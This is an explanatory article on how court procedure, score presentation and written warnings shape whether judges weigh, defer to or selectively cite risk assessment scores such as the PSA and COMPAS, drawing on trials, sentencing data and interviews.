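# How Court Procedure Can Make Judges Deliberate on Risk Assessment Scores

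## How a risk score reaches a judge, and what deliberating on it means

A risk assessment instrument is a checklist or statistical model that turns facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into an estimate of future arrest, violence or missed court dates. This estimate, the risk score, may be a number, a probability or a category such as "low risk". In the United States, many judges receive risk scores when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and about half the states use them in at least some sentencing. Parole boards use them when they decide whom to release from prison early. The score is usually advisory, which means the judge does not have to follow it.

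Legislatures and courts adopt these instruments hoping that judges will weigh the score along with everything else in the case. A judge may instead accept the score without thought, ignore it, or mention it only when it supports a decision already made. Court rules can discourage these habits by changing how the score looks on the page, when the judge sees it, what reasons the judge must write, and who may dispute the score.

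### From arrest to order

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its scoring rules are public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. According to *Triage Score* (2026), dozens of jurisdictions now provide the PSA to judges when they first decide whether to release a defendant.

Suppose police arrest a 27-year-old man named Reed for stealing power tools from a store and book him into jail. Eight months ago a court released him on a drug possession charge, which is still open. He has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for theft, and served no jail time for it. Six months ago he missed a hearing in the drug case because he was in the hospital. The court issued a warrant and withdrew it a week later.

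Before Reed sees a judge, a pretrial officer looks up his record. The officer follows the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organization that helps courts use the PSA. Under the manual, only adult criminal and court records count toward the score, not anything Reed says in an interview. His missed hearing therefore counts. It would not count if he had been in jail that day, or if the court had issued and withdrawn the warrant on the same day, but there is no exception for being in the hospital. Staff may tell the judge about the hospital, but they may not change the score.

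The officer enters nine factors and software does the arithmetic, since APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit scoring by hand. With the points in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), Reed's record comes out like this (a dash means that the factor plays no part in that score):

| Recorded fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 27 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
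| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence of 14 days or more | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No violence flag** |

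The weights differ because each factor was more strongly associated with some outcomes than with others in past cases. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on judges and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The judge then receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine inputs, the events behind them and, in most places, a recommendation.

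### Prediction and recommendation

Reed's two 4s are predictions, for example of how likely he is to miss court. To turn them into a recommendation for the judge, somebody has to decide which action suits which likelihood. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves that decision to a local team of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and others. The team draws up a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release, and a table of the conditions for each level. APPR keeps detention out of the grid because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it.

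Two local grids show how much this step depends on policy. In California, Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* places a defendant who scores 4 and 4 at Level 1 of 3, which means court-date reminders and the conditions that statute requires of everyone. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the same defendant at Risk Level 4 of 5. Without the hearing he missed because of his hospital stay, Reed would score 3 and 3, which would lower him to Level 2 in New Orleans but leave him at Level 1 in Calaveras.

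At the hearing, the judge may also consider how serious the charge is, what the lawyers and any victim report, and whether Reed has work, family and a place to live. Some of these facts can outweigh the score. APPR gives the example of a person with no record whom prosecutors charge with a first-degree violent offense. That person's scores will be very low, and many local teams write an exception for such cases. The judge then makes an order, which is called an override if it goes against the recommendation. For example, a Calaveras judge who added a monthly office visit to Reed's release would be overriding the recommendation.

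The judge must also answer a legal question, which depends on the stage of the case. At a bail hearing the defendant has not been convicted, so the judge may not aim to punish him. The judge asks whether the defendant will return to court and, in many states, whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. Some states consider only the risk that he will miss court, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) gives New York as an example. At sentencing the judge must decide what the offender deserves for a proven crime, and future risk is at most one consideration among several. A parole board takes the sentence as given and asks whether the prisoner can safely serve the rest of it outside prison.

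An accurate prediction may not address what the judge has to decide. In *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin (2026) argues that a prediction should match the legal test in the kind of harm, the period covered and whether something short of custody would control the risk. The PSA's new-arrest score covers any arrest for an offense that could carry jail time, including a misdemeanor citation, so Reed's score of 4 is weak evidence where a statute's test is danger of serious violence.

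### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, counting a tie as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one systematic review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, and another that found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing instruments in studies of more than 500 people. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. They found AUCs of 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag, which are good, fair and poor by the benchmarks they used. The violence flag's AUC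 is below the range in the pretrial review.

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether people given a 70% chance of appearing do appear 70% of the time, and few validation studies report that. The appearance rate for each score is probably more useful to a judge. In New Mexico, 90.0% of people with the lowest score for missed court attended their hearings, compared with 63.3% of those with Reed's score of 4 and 48.5% of those with a 6. The scale does sort people by risk, but almost half of those with the worst score came to court.

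A court that draws a line between "low" and "high" risk will make two kinds of error: false positives, who are classed as high risk but would have come to court, and false negatives, who are classed as low risk but fail to come. On the New Mexico figures, counting scores of 4 and above as high risk gives roughly 1,600 false positives and 1,350 false negatives. Raising the line to 6 cuts the false positives to about 340 but increases the false negatives to about 2,300. Statistics alone cannot determine which line is better, because that depends on how many people one would needlessly restrain to prevent one missed hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this choice normative.

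Violence is even harder to predict because it is rare. Of the 1,388 people with a violence flag, 87.3% had no new violent offense on record during release. Only 4.7% of the 9,484 people without a flag had one, but because this group was much larger, it included more than twice as many people with a new violent offense as the flagged group.

Courts learn of a false negative when the released person is arrested again, but they can't observe a false positive, because a person who is detained never gets the chance to show that he would have behaved. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe this as the selective labels problem, in which the judge's own decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Validation studies have the same problem, since they can count only the conduct of people whom judges released.

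A rate of 63 in 100 describes people with records like Reed's, but a judge cannot tell from it whether he belongs with the 63 or the 37. The facts that might help her (the hospital, a steady job, a sister who will drive him to court) are not among the nine inputs. Some American courts have excluded group statistics as irrelevant to the individual. Slobogin thinks this is a mistake, because all general knowledge about risk, including a psychiatrist's, comes from observing other people. On this view, the question is whether those people resemble the defendant.

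Risk assessment instruments do not always predict accurately for populations they were not validated on. Policy Research Associates, a research firm, reported that one common instrument failed to accurately predict missed court dates for Native American defendants in rural South Dakota, a group absent from earlier validation studies. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of COMPAS, a proprietary instrument, at sentencing before anyone had validated it on the state's population. The same PSA score can also correspond to different appearance rates in different places. The Calaveras grid lists a 73% likelihood of appearing for a score of 4, ten percentage points above the rate Severson and colleagues observed for that score in New Mexico.

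### Deliberation and its failures

A judge deliberates on a score when she weighs it against the facts of the case and the legal test, so that she can accept or reject it for reasons. A New Orleans judge deliberating on Reed's Level 4 would look at what produced it, hear about the hospital, and see that the missed hearing accounts for one point on each scale and that the pending drug charge is real. After deliberating, she might release him with reminders only, or she might decide that a second arrest within eight months calls for closer supervision.

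Deference, or rubber-stamping, means following the score or recommendation without weighing it, as when a judge sees "Level 4" and signs the matching order. Neglect means deciding as if the score had not been given. A third failure is selective citation, in which the judge chooses an outcome first, then quotes the score only if it supports that outcome. This is the hardest to detect because the written record makes the judge look attentive.

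Often the only figure court administrators have is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation. This rate doesn't distinguish these habits from each other or from deliberation. Suppose three judges each match the recommendation in 85 of 100 cases.

- Judge Adams never opens the report. She would have made the same 100 decisions without it, and 85 of them happen to match.
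- Judge Brown reads the recommendation first. Without it he would have matched in only 60 cases.
- Judge Cole decides alone, as Adams does, and then cites the score in the 85 cases where it supports her.

The judges differ in how much the score or recommendation influenced them, meaning how much seeing it changed their decisions. It had no influence on Adams or Cole. Seeing the recommendation raised Brown's agreement with it by 25 percentage points, but we can't tell from that alone whether it persuaded him or he gave in to it.

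Measuring a score's influence requires comparing similar cases in which the judge did and did not see it. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison using a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge choosing between cash bail and release on a signature received the PSA and its recommendation in some first hearings and not in others. In interim data, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the PSA and 69.9% of cases without it. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the recommendation, and showing it increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0).

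Low influence does not prove that a judge ignored the score, either. She may study it carefully and conclude that her first view of the case was right. The average effect can also be small because the recommendation draws some decisions toward it and pushes others away. Evidence of deliberation must therefore also come from other sources, such as the reasons a judge gives or the order in which she receives information.

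Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, law professors at Duke and the University of Virginia, took up the design of such procedures in *Judging Risk* (2020). They wanted decision-making arranged so as to encourage "actual deliberation", and they argued that due process requires more than the bare form of a hearing. Their roadmap has six parts:

1. Set the criteria for risk assessment in public.
2. Define which risks and needs the instrument should measure.
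3. Open the instrument to the public and to researchers.
4. Present the results in a form that judges can understand.
5. Structure the decision so that judges make better use of the results.
6. Monitor what happens in practice, through judicial review and by giving independent researchers the data.

The first three parts concern the instrument, and a legislature or agency can settle them before anyone like Reed is arrested. The other three concern the judge. Here Garrett and Monahan worried mainly that judges neglect the scores, having found that most low-risk offenders in Virginia did not get the alternative sentences for which they qualified. Their remedies therefore aim to get judges to use scores more, but a judge can do that without weighing them. Suppose a new rule led Judge Adams, who never opened the report, to sign whatever level the grid prints. Her decisions would agree with the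 score more often and be more influenced by it, but she would give Reed's hospital stay as little weight as before.

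## What judges do with risk scores in practice

Garrett and Monahan worried that judges neglect risk scores, while many lawyers worry that judges will defer to the scores. Researchers have studied both concerns with a randomized trial, comparisons of nearly identical cases on either side of a cutoff, and interviews. In the American courts they studied, judges often departed from the recommendation, so wholesale deference does not seem to be the usual problem. But many of the departures made decisions worse, and some judges cited scores mainly to justify decisions they had reached on other grounds.

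### The Dane County trial

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is the strongest evidence because the judge received a PSA in a random set of cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff scored every defendant but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not choose a case's group because they did not know which number came next. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense lawyer sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

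The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published for the 1,891 cases show where the 5.6-point rise in agreement came from:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Judge agreed with cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| **Judge agreed, all cases** | **659 of 943 (69.9%)** | **716 of 948 (75.5%)** |
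| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The PSA influenced the judge in both directions. When the recommendation was cash bail, seeing that recommendation made the judge 8.3 percentage points more likely to require cash. When it was a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return, seeing that recommendation made the judge 3.4 points more likely to grant one, although a difference that small could be due to chance. These shifts cancelled out, and the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, so the bail rate alone does not show the PSA's influence.

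The same figures give a rough idea of how often the judge could have deferred. Suppose the judge adopted the recommendation without reading it in some cases and decided the rest as they would have without the PSA. In cases without the PSA, 30.1% of decisions went against the recommendation, so only those could change. To reduce that disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, the judge would have had to defer in about 19% of cases, though the trial's margin of error allows a range of about 6% to 32%. The true share would be smaller if the recommendation sometimes persuaded the judge, and larger if seeing it sometimes made the judge less likely to agree with it. Even with the printout, the judge rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations.

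The design could understate the printouts' influence because the same judge decided both groups of cases, and may have learned from the printouts in even-numbered cases to guess the recommendation in odd-numbered ones.

More agreement did not make decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge required cash from someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who would not have. The selective labels problem applies to everyone who got cash bail, but randomization gets around much of it. Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to one more of these people per 100 cases in one group, that group must also have one fewer needless cash bail per 100 cases.

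In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 52.4% of cases without the PSA ended in a signature bond and no new arrest, compared with 53.1% of cases with it, which implies 0.7 fewer needless cash bails per 100 cases. The share with a signature bond and a new arrest was 22.4% without the PSA and 21.3% with it. Together, these differences amount to fewer than two errors avoided per 100 cases, too few to distinguish from chance. Using updated records, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests.

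Following every PSA recommendation would probably have made the decisions worse. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and was harsher than the judge overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that always following it would have produced more needless cash bail. Whether that is a worse result depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a missed hearing or a new crime. They tried weights from one-hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the evidence did not favor always following the PSA at any of them. For missed court dates, the evidence favored the judge's decisions when needless cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond.

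These interim results cover people who came before the court in the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial and later completed a final report. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes that report for the county. The foundation that paid for the PSA's development, working with state and local partners in Iowa, also asked the lab to run a randomized evaluation in Polk and Linn counties.

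### The quality of overrides

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have useful information that the instrument leaves out, or may be mistaken. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to find out which was more common, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. The recommendation was detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests, and some form of release for everyone else.

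The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention, or 18% overall. The reports still influenced their decisions. Defendants just below and just above the line where the recommendation changes from release to detention have very similar records, yet release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at that line. If the judges had always followed the recommendations, the drop would have been 100 points.

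Angelova and colleagues test whether a judge's overrides improve decisions by comparing the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They hold the rate fixed because a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who miss court or commit a new offense simply by releasing fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 go on to miss court or commit a new offense. Then rank the same 100 people by score and select the 80 with the lowest scores. If only 12 of those would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. A judge who follows the ranking would match the algorithm at any release rate, so this measure does not penalize strictness or leniency.

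The 80 people with the lowest scores include some whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Among defendants with a score of 4 or less, for example, some judges might release 85% and others nearly all. The researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate, then extended the trend to 100% to estimate what would happen if everyone in the group were released. They repeated this at many score cutoffs so that they could match each judge's release rate.

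On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show which judges fall into which category.

The better and worse judges look much the same in court records. They overrode recommendations about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar histories. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to differ in how they used facts the algorithm leaves out. For example, the report gives judges the defendant's address and, in about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer's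 warning of an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim. The worse judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to the warnings, which predict a lot.

The weaker judges also overreacted to cases in which police had arrested a released defendant for a serious violent offense. After hearing one, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, without detectably reducing misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting money bail, the weaker ones placed far more importance than the better ones on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The researchers consider this evidence about causes only suggestive.

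The city's procedure may have contributed to these results. Judges there generally decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never present, and public defenders gave only perfunctory information. Most of these overrides therefore came from judges who knew little about the defendant beyond what was in the report. Judges who hold a fuller hearing might make better overrides, but they would also encounter more misleading cues.

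The city's results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendations. The courts used different instruments, but the researchers also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county issued it, including the local policy on how much risk justifies cash bail. A policy that requires cash too readily will produce many needless cash bails even if the scores rank people well. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as each judge, so they tested only the ranking. A judge can therefore be right to reject a harsh policy and still be worse than the scores at ranking defendants by risk.

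### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA) applies to people convicted of drug and property felonies for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. Those who score below a cutoff receive a recommendation for an alternative sentence, such as probation or drug treatment. In practice, some alternative sentences include a short jail term in place of prison. The judge can refuse the recommendation.

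Judges reject the recommendation to give low-risk offenders an alternative sentence more often than not. According to data from the state's sentencing commission for fiscal year 2016, 46% of eligible offenders with a recorded score were low risk. Only 42% of those (1,433 of 3,396 people) got an alternative sentence, compared with 23% of higher-risk offenders. Overall, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 61% of cases. Judges varied widely, with individual judges giving alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of their low-risk offenders.

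The gap between 42% and 23% does not measure the NVRA's influence, because low-risk offenders tend to have shorter records and judges would have treated many of them more leniently anyway. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) estimated that influence more closely by comparing offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation changed some sentences, but most judges were not following it automatically.

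Some of the low compliance was probably due to neglect. In a survey in 2017 and 2018, only about half of the 85 Virginia judges who replied said they always or almost always considered the NVRA's results. One judge who paid them "very little attention" added, "I also don't go to psychics." Other judges blamed a shortage of treatment places. The NVRA's influence also seems to have weakened over time, as happened with pretrial scores in Kentucky.

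Some judges overrode the NVRA because the defendant was young. The NVRA gives young people higher scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long given them lighter sentences because they consider them less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. A judge who notices that a high score comes largely from the defendant's age and decides that a 20-year-old deserves another chance is deliberating, even if the result is more crime. Judges were also more likely to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores, which is much harder to defend.

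Virginia introduced the NVRA to send fewer low-risk people to prison without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after its introduction and found no net change in incarceration for nonviolent offenders. Judges had given shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, which left the total about the same. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. They found that incarceration would have fallen, but young offenders would have received harsher sentences.

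### Citing the score when it helps

Sentencing records cannot show whether a judge used the score to reach a decision or only to defend it afterwards. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Many of the judges described citing scores selectively. One said that when a victim wanted a defendant jailed and he disagreed, he would sometimes tell the courtroom that a risk assessment guided the court. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often opened by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, they would say they were ruling "despite" it and add a brief remark about the case.

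The judges had political reasons for doing this. Several feared appearing in the news if someone they released hurt somebody, and in two of the four counties they had to stand for reelection. A low score gives some protection against blame for a release. But the public never learns that a detained person with a low score would have behaved, so according to Esthappan, judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score. Stevenson and Doleac suspected a similar effect in Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced an instrument that could only recommend longer ones. They suggest that low scores protected judges from blame for being lenient.

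Judges can be deliberating even when they seem to use scores selectively. One judge told Esthappan that she dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack because the score came from a long criminal history. In another case, she detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Esthappan treats such decisions as moral judgments about particular charges. But the instrument used in the judge's court doesn't count weapons, and a deliberating judge should explain in court why such a fact outweighs the score. The test would be whether she gives the same fact the same weight when the score is high.

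The same judge may defer to a score or deliberate on it, depending on how much time he has. In the interviews, one judge said that scores were most useful when he had rushed into court without preparing. He would open the file, go straight to the number and skip the rest. When he had time, he looked for what had produced a high score and asked himself whether he agreed with it.

Interviews with 27 judges cannot establish how common any of these habits are, and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience. Still, judges' admissions are more credible than answers that flatter them. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. A judge who never opens the report, like Judge Adams, could truthfully give that answer, so the survey doesn't show how many judges consult the recommendations.

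### The wider research

Studies of courts and other agencies that adopted an instrument report larger effects than the Dane County trial, but their designs are weaker. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention*, combined 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with an instrument, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. If 40 in 100 people would be jailed without an instrument, 37% lower odds would reduce that to about 30.

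Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence behind those numbers as low and judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, some places introduced other reforms at the same time, such as new alternatives to detention, and the studies did not separate the effects. A fall in the jail population after a court adopts an instrument may therefore have little to do with how judges read the scores.

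An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the score. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, asked judges to read about a fictional adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. Some read a version with few risk factors and others a version with several. Within each group, some judges also learned the rating from an assessor's risk tool. The rating made no significant difference to where the judges would place the adolescent, or to how blameworthy or treatable they thought he was. But it led them to recommend more intensive programs for the high-risk adolescent and to agree more about which programs he needed.

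This suggests that a rating may influence the details of a decision more than the main choice. However, only about 7% of the judges invited gave usable answers. The experiment divided 139 of them into four groups of 28 to 45, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The judges also didn't face a crowded courtroom or an angry victim.

In their 2026 review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had very modest effects at most, and that there is no sign of over-reliance. They cite the frequent overrides in Virginia, Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, and the NVRA's declining influence. They give the agreement rate in Dane County as 70% for cases with the PSA, but that is the rate for cases without it. The correct rate is 75.5%, which would hardly change their conclusion.

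Their conclusion is reasonable for the courts that researchers have studied. But they acknowledge that the good studies cover only a few instruments, almost all in the United States, and that few follow judges long enough to see whether their reliance on scores grows. They also did not attempt an exhaustive search of the literature.

Average effects are also a poor test for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output even when other information contradicts it. This bias would do harm in the minority of cases where the score omits something important, like the hospital stay behind Reed's missed hearing. A judge could override half of all detention recommendations and still overlook such facts in the other half. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave too little weight to pretrial officers' warnings, which could be a sign of automation bias. But they gave too much weight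 to out-of-state addresses, which the algorithm also left out, so poor judgment explains their record at least as well.

### Near-total agreement among immigration officers

Outside the courts, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports noncitizens, almost always agree with their risk assessment tool, at least when it recommends detention. They use the tool to decide whom to hold. Until June 2017 it could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed release as an option and cut referrals by two-thirds, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

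Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after a policy change in the risk assessment software. The change cut the chance of release by about half, from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Hausman suggests that the officers complied because they lack a judge's independence and answer to their supervisors.

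Even these officers did not simply defer, however. Before the change, they overrode well over half of the recommendations for release. Their record looks different beside those of the judges, with the Virginia figures as Hausman gives them:

| Who decided | Overrode the lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge, with the PSA | 11% | 48% |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
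| Sentencing judges in Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers | Well over half | Almost never |

The bail judges mostly accepted recommendations to release and rejected about half of those to detain or require cash. The Virginia judges and the ICE officers tended to follow harsher recommendations more readily than lenient ones. In each setting, officials seem to have followed a recommendation more readily when it matched their usual practice. The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on which recommendations the tool makes. An ICE office whose tool recommends detention nine times out of ten will report very high agreement, even if its officers used to reject most recommendations for release.

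## How the score is presented, and whether written warnings work

A judge can weigh a score only if she understands what it means, which is why Garrett and Monahan made clear presentation one of the six parts of their roadmap. It is also one of the easiest parts to change, since a court can often redesign a form without a new statute or longer hearings. Wisconsin's highest court took a similar approach in *State v. Loomis* by requiring written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores. But experiments suggest that scores can change how people decide without their noticing, and that general warnings do little to improve those decisions.

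### One estimate in several forms

COMPAS reports risk as a number from 1 to 10. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) explains that this number ranks a person against a "norm group" of people who took the assessment earlier. Someone in the lowest tenth of that group gets a 1, someone in the next tenth gets a 2, and so on. Northpointe, the company that created COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

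Suppose a court has convicted Reed, and his COMPAS report gives him an 8 for violent reoffending. Suppose also that police arrest 20% of people with that score for a violent crime within two years. This is about the rate that the news organization ProPublica found among people whom the violence scale had marked as likely to offend, according to figures that Freeman cites. The report could present the estimate in at least four ways:

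| Form | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Category | High risk of violence |
| Rank | 8 out of 10 |
| Percentage | 20% chance of arrest for a violent crime within two years |
| Frequency | Of 100 people with this score, 20 are arrested for a violent crime within two years and 80 are not |

A judge who sees only "high risk" might not guess that four out of five people with that label have no new arrest for violence. A rank may be worse, because "8 out of 10" is easy to misread as an 80% chance. If the score is instead given as a percentage or a frequency, with the outcome and period stated, the judge can compare the prediction with the legal test. A frequency also shows her that 80 of every 100 such people have no new arrest for violence. But it may help her picture one of the 20 who do, so it won't necessarily make the risk seem lower.

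Comparisons can mislead too. In the New Mexico study of the PSA, 12.7% of people with a violence flag had a new violent offense, compared with 4.7% of people without one. Someone writing a report could truthfully state that the flagged group was 2.7 times as likely to commit a violent offense, or that its risk was eight percentage points higher. The first description sounds much more alarming, and a judge who reads it without the underlying rates cannot tell how large the risk is.

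### Who decides what counts as high risk

Northpointe chose the COMPAS cut-offs, which depend on the norm group. Scores of 8, 9 and 10 are labeled "high risk" and cover the top three tenths of that group, so about 30% of its members will be labeled high risk however much crime they commit. If violent crime fell by half and Northpointe updated the norm group, about 30% of the new group would still be labeled high risk.

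Northpointe writes in its own guide, which Freeman quotes, that someone can get a high score without being likely to commit a violent crime if the norm group consists mainly of people with a low risk of violence. Northpointe built its norm groups from more than 30,000 assessments made in 2004 and 2005, with four groups for men and four for women. A man and a woman who both score 8 may therefore have quite different chances of reoffending.

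The line could instead be a fixed probability, but somebody would still have to choose it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk should count as high, and whether the line should be lower for violent crimes. If a court detained everyone with a probability *p* of committing a violent crime, it would detain (1 − *p*)/*p* people needlessly for each person who would have committed one. That is one person at a 50% risk, about two at 35% and four at 20%.

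A legislature or sentencing commission could debate in public whether preventing one violent crime justifies needlessly detaining four people. When a report gives only a risk label, the developer's answer to that question looks to the judge like a scientific finding.

### Facts counted twice, or in the wrong direction

A score can lead a judge to count the same fact twice. Three of Reed's five points on the PSA's new-arrest scale came from his pending drug charge, which the prosecutor will probably also mention at the hearing. The judge may then treat the charge and the score as separate reasons for caution.

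Youth causes a different problem because, as with Virginia's NVRA, it raises an offender's score but makes him less blameworthy. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) quoted an example from Wisconsin's Department of Corrections. An offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will score medium or high on the COMPAS violence scale, even if he has never committed a violent offense.

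Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin argue that a judge may see only that a young defendant is "high risk of violence", without learning that his age is probably the main reason, according to a summary by Giving Compass, a website for charitable donors. The judge may then take the label as evidence of a dangerous character. Stevenson and Slobogin warn that judges "might unknowingly and unintentionally use youth as a blame-aggravator", when the same judges would treat youth as a reason for leniency if they considered it directly. A report could reduce this danger by showing what the defendant's score would be if he were 40.

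An experiment with judges found a similar reversal with poverty. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a fictional drug offender. Some judges read about a casual construction worker who had left high school early, and others about a computer technician with a degree. Within each group, some judges also received risk assessment information, which was the same for both men. The likelihood that the judge would choose jail or prison was:

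| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The risk information made almost no difference on average across the two defendants, but it reversed which of them the judges treated more harshly. Skeem and colleagues suggest that judges first saw poverty as a hardship that partly excused the crime. Once the report drew their attention to risk, they may have seen poverty as a reason to expect more crime, and so found the same score more worrying when the defendant was poor.

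The experiment tested one moderate-to-high-risk case, which the researchers wrote so that either probation or incarceration would be reasonable. Skeem and colleagues expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges have more information and meet the people involved. Still, the participants were real judges, and the result shows that accurate information about risk can change how judges interpret other facts in the file.

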